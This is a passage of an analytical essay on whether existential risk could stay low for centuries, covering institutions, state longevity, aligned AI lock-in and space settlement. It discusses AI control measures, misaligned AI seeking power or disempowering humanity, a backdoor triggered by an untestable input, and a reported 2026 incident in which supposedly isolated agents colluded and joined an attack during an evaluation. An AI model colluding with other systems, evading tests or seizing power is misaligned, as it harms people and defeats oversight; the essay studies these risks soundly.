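We can reasonably expect people to reduce a danger when few actors control it, a cheap substitute exists and no one loses power by giving it up. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which make up most of Ord's estimate, don't fit these conditions well. Many laboratories can do the relevant biology, the same research produces medicines, and companies and governments expect AI to give them an advantage over their rivals.

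## Whether institutions could keep risk low for centuries

Each reduction in the previous section dealt with one danger. A long future would require people to keep every serious danger under control, including those from things nobody has invented yet. Ord calls this condition existential security. He hopes that better institutions and a wiser humanity could provide it.

### Existential security

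Ord defines existential security as a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity has to end the dangers it already faces and build lasting safeguards against new ones. He compares ending present dangers to fighting the latest fire, and building safeguards to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

Ord considers zero risk impossible. He wants humanity to limit the total risk over its whole future and treat the limit as a budget that every generation has to share. His estimate of the risk over the next hundred years, 1 in 6, would already exceed a limit of 10%. If people cut that risk to 5%, about 5% would remain for all later centuries together, or roughly 1 in 185,000 per century if spread evenly over a million years.

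Ord thinks keeping risk low for centuries may be easier than it sounds, because some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once. Knowledge about dangers carries over, and institutions that manage them can too. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. People don't have to foresee every danger now, as long as they take each new one seriously from the start.

To keep risk low for centuries, humanity would need foresight, coordination between countries, and what Ord calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience, self-discipline and unity. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still immature. A group can have a virtue that most of its members lack. A country with a compulsory pension fund, for example, can be patient even if few of its citizens would save on their own.

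### How much unity and patience could achieve

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how far such virtues could bring risk down. If a country with 5% of the world's people prevents a global catastrophe, 95% of the lives it saves are abroad. A government that cares only about its own citizens counts a twentieth of the benefit. If all countries merged, the new government would count the whole benefit, so reducing existential risk would be 20 times as important to it. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

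Only India and China have at least 5% of the world's population, though he says many countries do. Each has about 17 or 18%, so unity would raise their stake about sixfold. It would raise the United States' stake about 24-fold and Britain's over 100-fold. The correction doesn't change his conclusion much, since even a factor of 100 is far too small.

A better reply is that a twentyfold rise in the importance of safety could produce almost any fall in risk, depending on what safety costs. If doubling the money spent on safety always halves the risk, a government with 20 times the stake should spend about 4.5 times as much, and the risk would fall 4.5-fold. If every extra billion dollars removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, the risk would fall 20-fold. If a single expensive measure would remove a danger completely, the larger stake might make it worth buying.

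Unity can also remove the reason for a danger, since two rivals that keep nuclear weapons only because they fear each other would have no use for them if they became one country. Uniting wouldn't stop a small group from releasing a pathogen, though, and a world government might become a permanent tyranny. The reply also doesn't explain why rival countries would unite.

Thorstad also doubts that institutions could make governments patient enough. He agrees that citizens' assemblies and official commissioners for future generations can make governments more patient, and that such changes have already increased concern about climate change. But Ord's argument requires great sacrifices for the distant future from people who are mostly impatient, and Thorstad sees no mechanism that would produce them. He expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

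He is equally doubtful about Bostrom's suggestion that humanity's "sanity level" might rise as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. These trends are gradual and familiar, and Bostrom attributed the hope to "an optimist".

Thorstad leaves open the possibility that several virtues together might be enough. A 10,000-fold reduction in risk is the same as halving it 13 or 14 times, which seems less hopeless because different institutions could contribute different halvings. But these institutions would have to work independently of one another, and nobody has identified 13 that would do so.

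### Who would pay for safety

People might buy much more safety, even without growing wiser, if governments served their existing interests better. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. A country that pays for it can't keep the benefits from other countries, so each would prefer that others pay. Much of the benefit also goes to future generations, who can't yet vote or contribute. Governments can pass some of the cost on to them by borrowing, but people alive today still have to decide that the spending is worthwhile.

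Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that individuals face the same problem. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but someone who works for one bears a large part of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. They still think governments could do far more without asking anyone to care about the distant future. Their argument uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to rules on road safety and pollution.

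They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to get a 17% risk over the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. At that rate, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and calculate the benefit to the United States like this:

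1. The measures reduce the risk of catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five out of nine people, so this saves an average of about 181,500 American lives.
3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses for preventing a death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and is worth 7% less for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

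About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious numbers. If the measures reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more likely, and the government uses its main estimate of the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The first step is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much these measures would reduce the risk. On the cautious numbers, they would have to cut it by about 0.06 percentage points to justify their cost. That is a thirtieth of the assumed total, which seems plausible. But if the true risk were only a tenth as high, they would have to eliminate a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

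The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on estimates of unprecedented disasters. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad as Covid have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost, and about ten times what the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.

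Countries could justify spending still more if they cooperated. On the cautious numbers, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost.

### What cost-benefit analysis leaves out

The calculation gives little weight to anything that mainly helps later generations. The clearest example is a refuge, a large shelter where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save hardly anyone alive today, so it fails the ordinary test even if it would greatly improve humanity's chance of recovering.

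Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay to act on their moral beliefs. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. There is some evidence that people could be persuaded. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but the share was 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences. However, survey respondents don't have to pay for their answers, as taxpayers would.

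They also argue that a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that cared enormously about the distant future. The best measures already pass the ordinary test, and each further measure removes less risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the chance of escape lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, to 0.5%. If a second measure then halves the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the total falls by only another 0.25 points.

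This is a good argument about the risk in the next few decades. But over a very long future, later halvings of the risk matter as much as early ones, because each doubles the time humanity can expect to survive. People alive today gain far less from the later halvings. On the cautious numbers, halving the present risk would be worth about $600 billion a year to the United States, while halving a risk of 0.02% per century would be worth about $650 million. A government that acted in the interests of living citizens would have good reason to start reducing risk and to maintain the safeguards it had, but it might stop well short of Thorstad's 0.01% per century.

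### Whether states get weaker with age

Safeguards also have to last, and most depend on states. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studies how long states survive using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to see how the risk of death changes with age.

Their main dataset, MOROS (short for "mortality of states"), contains 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They also used 291 political units from Seshat, a historical databank. In both, the risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by members of the team, adds that the pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end when a ruling family has no clear heir. An earlier study of 42 empires found no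 effect of age.

A person's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much past 100. But the risk for states stops rising, so a few last far longer than the rest. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the early rise in states' risk, including growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that take too much from the population, but they haven't shown which is responsible.

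The rise may not be real, because short-lived states may be missing from the data. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) points out that a state that collapsed quickly may have left no trace, or historians may have classed it as a revolt. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat data at 100-year intervals, so they could easily have missed a state that existed only between two sampling dates.

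This could create the pattern even if every state had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, whatever its age. Suppose a state that lasts ten years has about a 10% chance of getting into the database, and one that lasts a century has a 63% chance. About 22% of all states would end within 50 years, but only about 7% of the recorded ones would. In the records, a ten-year-old state would appear to have less than a 0.1% chance of ending in the next year, and a 200-year-old state about a 0.45% chance.

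Wand found that a model of this kind fits the MOROS data practically as well as the one Scheffer and colleagues prefer, and the Seshat data slightly less well. He doesn't claim to have refuted them. The disagreement matters less for existential security than it seems, because in either model old states are no safer than states a few centuries old. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, a state has less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years.

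### How far the evidence carries over

In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the end of a state can mean the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another, or the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire. In the last two cases, farmers and tax collectors may have carried on much as before. The dates are also uncertain. According to the BBC article, the eastern Roman Empire could have ended in 1453, in 1204 or with its losses in the seventh century, so the team used both early and late estimates.

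Kemp left out city-states and 30 other cases whose dates or statehood were doubtful. Among them were the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted for many centuries, so the data may understate how long the most durable states can survive.

Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that modern technology and international economic cooperation might make modern states more stable, and that nobody knows whether the premodern pattern still applies. He also said that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chance of survival. This suggests that a better constitution may do little to help a state last longer, but no premodern state had institutions for managing global risks, so the effect of such institutions is untested.

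A safeguard can outlive the state that runs it, as control of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons did. When the country broke up in 1991, it left weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996, the other three had sent theirs to Russia, with financial help from the United States.

So institutions don't need to last for a million years if somebody replaces each one soon after it fails. Suppose that existential risk is 20% per century without safeguards and zero with them, that safeguards work for 200 years on average, and that people then take ten years to restore them. Humanity would be unprotected about 5% of the time, and the risk would be about 1% per century. That is much lower than 20%, but still 100 times a post-peril risk of 0.01%. To reach 0.01%, humanity could go without safeguards for only about 16 days per century.

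Backups would help a great deal. If two independent safeguards could each prevent every catastrophe, and each were absent 5% of the time, both would be absent about 0.2% of the time, and the risk would be about 0.05% per century. With three such safeguards, the risk would be well below 0.01%. Real safeguards are not independent, because a world war or a global depression could disable all of them together, probably when people needed them most.

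Backups also don't help where every country has to do its part. If a deadly pandemic could start in any of 200 countries, and each neglected its laboratories 5% of the time, about ten would be neglecting them at any moment. Institutions would therefore find it easier to keep risk low for centuries if any one of several countries could stop the catastrophe, as with deflecting an asteroid, than if a single careless country could cause it.

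### Organisations that have lasted

Some organisations have outlived most states. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that existed in 1520 and still survived in recognisable form, about 70 of them universities. The others included the Catholic Church and the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man. Including Iceland's is generous, since the Danish king abolished it in 1800 and it did not meet again until 1845.

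This shows that an organisation can last 500 years, but it gives little indication of how likely that is, because nobody knows how many institutions existed in 1520. Those on the list also survived partly by changing. A medieval university taught theology, law and medicine in Latin, and its founders would recognise little in a modern one. Washington State University quotes Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, as saying that the societies that came through crises and lived much longer also "had to reinvent themselves in the process". An organisation founded to prevent catastrophes could reinvent itself too, and end up doing something else.

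The Dutch water boards are a closer comparison. They have maintained dikes and drainage since the Middle Ages. The Rijnland board, in the west of the country, dates from the thirteenth century. It has survived the rule of counts, Spanish kings, a republic and a modern monarchy, and it still raises its own taxes. Its taxpayers live behind the dikes, so they benefit directly, and they see why the taxes are needed when there is an occasional flood.

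Even so, the dikes have failed many times. In 1953 a storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people, although engineers had warned that the defences were too low. The government then built much stronger ones. Water boards could learn from such disasters because most of the country survived them, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. An institution that prevents one may go centuries without a disaster and have to persuade each new generation that it is still necessary.

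### Bodies that represent the future

Several countries have tried to represent future generations in government. Their experience is short and mostly concerns the environment and public spending rather than existential risk.

In 2001, Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations that could demand information from the government and comment on new laws. After the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another, and it later abolished the post. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, with the power to investigate complaints about the environment. At the start of 2012, a new constitution took away the office's independence and made its head a deputy to the general ombudsman.

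Weaker bodies have lasted longer. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. It studies long-term questions but does not usually handle legislation. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can make recommendations but can't overrule anyone. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though the First Minister gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons.

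Four cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Thorstad's expectation that people will not keep a body that is much more patient than they are. In Israel and Hungary, politicians rather than voters removed such bodies. A body that only gives advice threatens nobody and may survive for that reason, but it can't force a government to make a large sacrifice.

International bodies have the same weakness. In September 2024 the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding advisory opinion that fairness between generations should guide how countries interpret their legal duties on climate change. The General Assembly has set up a panel of 21 scientists that is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, but three nuclear-armed countries, Britain, France and Russia, voted against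 creating it.

Governments have made the most progress on pandemics. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement after three years of negotiation. They left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex. The agreement gives the organisation no power to impose lockdowns or change national laws. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organisation, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

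The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has stronger powers, because its inspectors can visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons. But they need the government's cooperation. North Korea expelled them in 2009 and then tested more bombs. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites. An inspection system that governments can leave during a conflict gives the least protection at the most dangerous times. No major power has yet agreed to one that it cannot leave.

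## Whether advanced AI would end the danger or prolong it

Many people who believe the time of perils hypothesis expect advanced AI, rather than human institutions, to keep risk low for thousands of years. They think AI is the greatest danger humanity faces, and also the most likely way out of danger if people build it safely.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI is the largest existential risk at present.
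2. If people build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals they intended, it can manage the other risks.
3. People can make this protection last.
4. So if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, existential risk will fall sharply and stay low.

Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as the largest risk, but on Ord's estimates the other risks would still total about 7.4% a century once the danger from AI had passed. AI would have to reduce those risks about 740-fold to bring them down to Thorstad's 0.01% a century.

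Bostrom suggested in 2014 how advanced AI might end the danger. According to *High risk, low reward*, his idea is that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Such an entity could stop states from fighting each other and catch anyone preparing a weapon of mass destruction.

Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that advanced AI would end the danger. In his 2022 forum post, he said he was rejecting only the arguments that do not appeal to AI. His criticisms of the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore do not address the most popular argument for the time of perils hypothesis.

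### Bernard's eighteen premises

David Bernard examined that argument in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. He tested the conclusion that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than other good causes, because aligned AI would secure a vast and happy future. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that risk will fall, and Bernard counted 18 premises it might require.

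| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now | (1) People will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically. (2) They will have strong incentives to use it. (3) Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. (4) Some misaligned AI will seek power. (5) Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. (6) Other risks are serious, but won't certainly kill everyone first. |
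| Aligned AI makes risk very low | (7) It can solve the other existential risks. (8) It eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. (9) It stays aligned indefinitely. (10) Bad actors never control it. (11) No unknown danger defeats it. |
| The future is long and good | (12) Aligned AI produces a lot of value. (13) Human lives are good. (14) Animal lives are not too bad. (15) Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. (16) Humanity does not meet aliens. |
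| Morality gives this future great weight | (17) The value of separate lives adds up. (18) Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least don't count for less and less the later they come. |

Bernard calculates what follows if all 18 premises are necessary, independent and equally probable. The table also shows the same calculation for premises 7 to 11 alone.

| Credence in each premise | All 18 are true | Premises 7 to 11 are true |
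|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 69 billion | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 in 260,000 | 3% |
| 75% | 0.56% | 24% |

(For 25%, Bernard prints a figure 100 times too high.)

He warns readers to give these numbers little weight. He doesn't defend any particular credence, but he thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable because it requires so many uncertain premises to all be true. In the comments on the Rethink Priorities report, he said he felt least sure about whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He found the premise that there are no unknown dangers the least plausible.

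Like Chappell, Bernard accepts that a low credence doesn't settle what to do, because so much is at stake. But he thinks people who rely on this argument alone must be willing to act on a probability below 1%, and perhaps on a tiny one. The argument would count for much less under theories of decision-making that give less weight to small probabilities. He also points out other reasons to reduce existential risk, so rejecting this argument wouldn't make the work pointless.

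### Whether the premises can be multiplied

Bernard admits that his calculation may commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". This means splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying these probabilities without asking how likely each step would be if the earlier ones were true.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be easy to understand and control. If it is, each of premises 7 to 11 has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30%, compared with 3% if they were independent. If the same assumptions applied to all 18 premises, the chance that all of them are true would be 7.5% instead of 1 in 260,000.

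Bernard agrees that many of the premises are probably correlated. For example, an AI that can solve the other risks is more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI. But correlation can also lower the chance that all the premises are true. A more capable AI could do more damage if its goals changed or a dictator took control of it, and Bernard notes that developers may have to give up some capability to make AI safer. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true can be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how they are correlated.

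The wording of premises 4 and 5 is also a problem. If AI permanently disempowers humanity, no safe period will follow, so the argument can only need a significant *chance* of disempowerment, as in Bernard's summary of premise 4. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of disempowering humanity may be certain that this chance is significant, and so shouldn't multiply the total by 10%.

Most of the list is irrelevant to whether risk will fall. Animals may suffer terribly in a future where humans are perfectly safe, and if premises 1 to 5 are false, AI is less dangerous than many people fear. The premises that matter are something like 7 to 11, and even those aren't strictly necessary, because risk could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Bernard's smallest numbers are therefore far too low as estimates of the chance that existential risk will fall.

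### Why Shulman expects very low risk

The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* argues that people will keep creating new threats while old ones linger, and estimates that humanity will last about another 8,200 years. In a short but influential comment on the post in September 2022, Shulman replied that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero.

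He expected wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Local factories could rebuild damaged supply chains, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

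Most of these protections work against particular dangers. Bernard doubts that even advanced AI could prevent a supervolcanic eruption, but Shulman's argument only requires people to survive one. Treaty enforcement matters more, because the same system could enforce bans on weapons nobody has invented yet.

Another commenter objected that misaligned AI might still destabilise a world that had aligned AI, and put the risk of extinction at 1–5% per century. Someone defending Shulman's view replied that the risk was about 1 in a million. At present, a misaligned AI could grow explosively because the Solar System has room for trillions of AI systems per person. If aligned systems had already filled that room, a new misaligned one would be hugely outnumbered and have few resources to grow with.

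At a risk of 5% per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 1,350 years, and at 1 in a million, about 69 million years. But the reply describes a world in which aligned AI has already won, and gives no reason to think that people will reach it.

Shulman thought they had a better than even chance, partly because the world would keep "bouncing around" until it settled into something stable. But extinction is stable too. If each century brought a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 20% chance of catastrophe, safety would come first only about a third of the time. Also, some stable worlds would be tyrannies.

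### How protection could last for millions of years

Shulman later developed the idea of lasting stability in much more detail with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. Their essay *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) assumes that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

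States have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or soldiers joined a rebellion. AI systems don't age, and aligned ones would not join a coup. An institution that governed the whole world would also have no foreign enemies. Removing old age might matter less than it seems, since Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

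The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Written laws become ambiguous as the world changes, but the institution could store a whole artificial mind that understood the goal and ask it about new cases. To guard against copying errors, it could keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. Keeping copies in different parts of the world would also protect against local disasters.

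Perfect copying doesn't stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For important decisions, it could start up fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each of them differently, and let them discuss it.
- AI systems that had learned less, and so had had less opportunity to change, could supervise the more experienced ones.
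- Other systems could test them in simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

An institution that still feared change could avoid new ideas or stop technological progress altogether. That would also stop people from inventing new weapons. But Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and if progress stopped too early, nobody could leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable.

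Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. In principle, it could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems. Less drastically, it could have one AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power for a system that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell 100-fold, the surveillance would cost about 7% of 2022 world output. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival power.

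They are most confident about preserving information and preventing rebellion, and less confident about aligning AI and keeping its goals stable. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted changes to its goals. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since it wouldn't require any progress. They regard aliens as the main threat to stability over billions of years. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson also expects any power that dominated the Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

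### Where this could fail

*AGI and Lock-in* describes what would be possible and says little about how likely people are to do it. Even if all its claims are correct, an institution could last a million years without keeping any humans alive. Finnveden and colleagues don't count pandemics as a threat to such an institution, because computers can't catch diseases and an AI civilisation wouldn't need humans. Existential risk would fall only if the institution's goals included protecting humans.

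Its safeguards also depend on errors being independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the copies share a hidden flaw, a majority vote can't bring the chance of failure below that, however many copies vote. AI systems with the same design and training seem particularly likely to share flaws. Using different designs would help, but then people would have to align each one. Finnveden and colleagues also worry that hackers could do worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything.

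Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for an institution with no rivals, because it could use slow, expensive methods and ban AI that it didn't understand. But the institution has to become dominant first, and until then, when people would need these safeguards most, its rivals may gain an advantage by being less careful.

### Several powers instead of one

Perhaps no one will ever become dominant. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several AI institutions, each built to last, had conflicting values. Stability could then make things worse, because the institutions would keep their values and survive, whereas human enemies sometimes change their minds or die.

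More powers also mean more possible wars. Two rivals form one pair, while twenty form 190. If every pair were equally likely to start a catastrophic war, each pair's risk would have to be 1/190 of the risk between two lone rivals to keep the total the same.

Shulman argues that rivals could jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty, and each could inspect them before handing over any power. This would let governments guarantee that their successors will keep a promise, which they can't normally do. But the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a flaw in the systems, and a government that expected to win the AI race might refuse to sign.

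### More inventions, sooner

AI could also speed up the invention of other weapons. Bernard mentions bioengineering and arms races as ways even aligned AI might increase existential risk.

Suppose somebody invents a new weapon every 25 years, and each one adds a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until people have a defence. Each defence takes 20 years of research and 5 years of construction. Suppose AI then makes all research ten times faster but doesn't speed up construction. Each weapon is now a threat for 7 years instead of 25. But a new weapon arrives every 2.5 years, so there are usually two or three without a defence, and the total risk rises from 1% to about 2.8% a year.

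If only a few such weapons can be discovered, faster research still leaves humanity better off overall, because each one threatens it for less time, but if there is no end to them, faster research makes the danger permanently worse. So premise 11, that no unknown danger defeats aligned AI, depends partly on whether dangerous inventions ever run out, which nobody knows.

### Failures that appear later

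*The discount rate is not zero* points out that AI might be aligned at first and become misaligned later, or that someone might steal or manipulate it. People would have to keep guarding against these possibilities, although alignment is often discussed as a problem that will be either solved or not. The risk from AI would then be a state risk as well as a transition risk.

To see how reliable AI would have to be, suppose people replace their most important AI systems once a year, and a bad replacement would cause an existential catastrophe. Keeping the risk below 0.01% per century would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in a million replacements. We would need about three million successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Simulations could provide that many trials, but they would count as evidence only if the simulations were realistic enough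 to show what the AI would do with real power.

Some failures might never show up in tests. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an AI that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Testers can't work out the factors, so they can't run the test, but the AI could easily check them if somebody supplied them later. Developers might catch this by examining the AI's internal computations, or by supervising it closely whenever it received an unfamiliar input. Either method would have to work on systems far more complicated than any that people fully understand today.

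### The situation in late 2026

Recent events are evidence mostly about whether people can build AI safely and whether rivals will cooperate while they do it, and they cannot show whether an aligned AI would stay aligned for a million years. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. This is evidence against relying on many similar AI systems to keep each other in check, though these agents had none of the safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* describes for a stable institution. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development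 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists his proposals as outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which makes cooperation somewhat more plausible but is far from an enforceable treaty between rivals.

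## Whether settling space or recovering from collapse would secure survival

Wealth, better institutions and advanced AI would lower existential risk mainly by preventing disasters, while settling space and recovering from collapse would let humanity survive the disasters that still happen.

### The case for several worlds

*High risk, low reward* quotes Sagan's view that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" simply to stay alive. Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends the idea in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that everyone on Earth depends on a single biosphere, and that relying on one is riskier than relying on several.

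Suppose humanity lives on three self-sustaining worlds, each with a 10% risk of destruction per century. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three worlds perish in the same century is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% risk of a disaster that would destroy all three together, the total rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.999, or about 2.1%. Seven more worlds would reduce the chance of losing every world to independent disasters to 1 in 10 billion, but the total risk would still be about 2%.

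The 0.1% figure also depends on survivors resettling a lost world before the next century begins. The chance of losing all three worlds within ten centuries is about 1% if they always do and 28% if they never do.

A settlement that depends on Earth adds little protection. If a city on Mars can't make its own medicines or computer chips, a disaster that ends deliveries from Earth will eventually kill its people too. Nobody has yet lived away from Earth without supplies from it. *Space Case* (2025), a sceptical essay, treats settlement as a fantasy that will probably never come true, and faults even books critical of the idea for not saying so. It concedes that both sides rely on beliefs about the future that nobody can prove.

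### Which dangers distance would stop

Ćirković puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at about 1 in 100 million per year. He concludes that without space technology, natural disasters will let humanity survive for only a minuscule fraction of the time that Earth stays habitable. The asteroid risk alone would let humanity survive much longer than he suggests, for an average of 100 million years, or about a tenth of the billion years that Earth stays habitable. Humanity's chance of surviving for all of that time would be only about 1 in 22,000, but its risk of extinction from an asteroid over the next thousand years is just 1 in 100,000. Natural disasters are a good reason to settle space eventually, but they give no reason to expect that doing so would greatly reduce risk soon.

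Thorstad accepts that settling space could greatly reduce natural risk, because asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But he objects that natural risk is a tiny part of total existential risk. On Ord's estimates, removing all natural risk would lower existential risk over the next hundred years from about 16.67% to 16.66%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI could take control of all life on Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars. He finds it equally hard to believe that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen couldn't get it to another planet.

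The distances between stars would give better protection. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster coming from another star. This works only for dangers that travel slower than light, because the warning has to arrive first. Thorstad replies that humanity is many millennia away from settling space on this scale. At a risk of 20% per century, it would have only about a 1% chance of surviving the next two millennia.

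### Settlements that cut themselves off

Rendall replies to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He starts from Ord's observation that many dangers, such as war, disease and tyranny, are more likely to reach one planet if they have reached another. Ord thinks misaligned AI would probably affect every settled planet. Rendall disagrees, because an AI can travel between planets as a signal only if somebody at the other end receives it.

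Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction. Rendall expects many of these groups to work hard to prevent contact with other worlds, and they might build their own AI to help. With enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the settlements' chances of survival are independent. Suppose ten of them cut themselves off, and each has a 20% chance of surviving a hostile AI. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 89%. If their survival depends only on whether the AI searches the Solar System for people, either all ten survive or none do, and the probability that at least one survives is still 20%.

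A commenter on Rendall's post pointed out that a hostile AI could send a weapon instead of a signal, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall doubted that an AI would bother to attack people hidden so far away. The commenter replied that an AI with no reason to attack a colony on Pluto may also have no reason to kill the isolated inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in which case it wouldn't cause human extinction even without the colony. An AI that wants every available resource has a motive to attack both.

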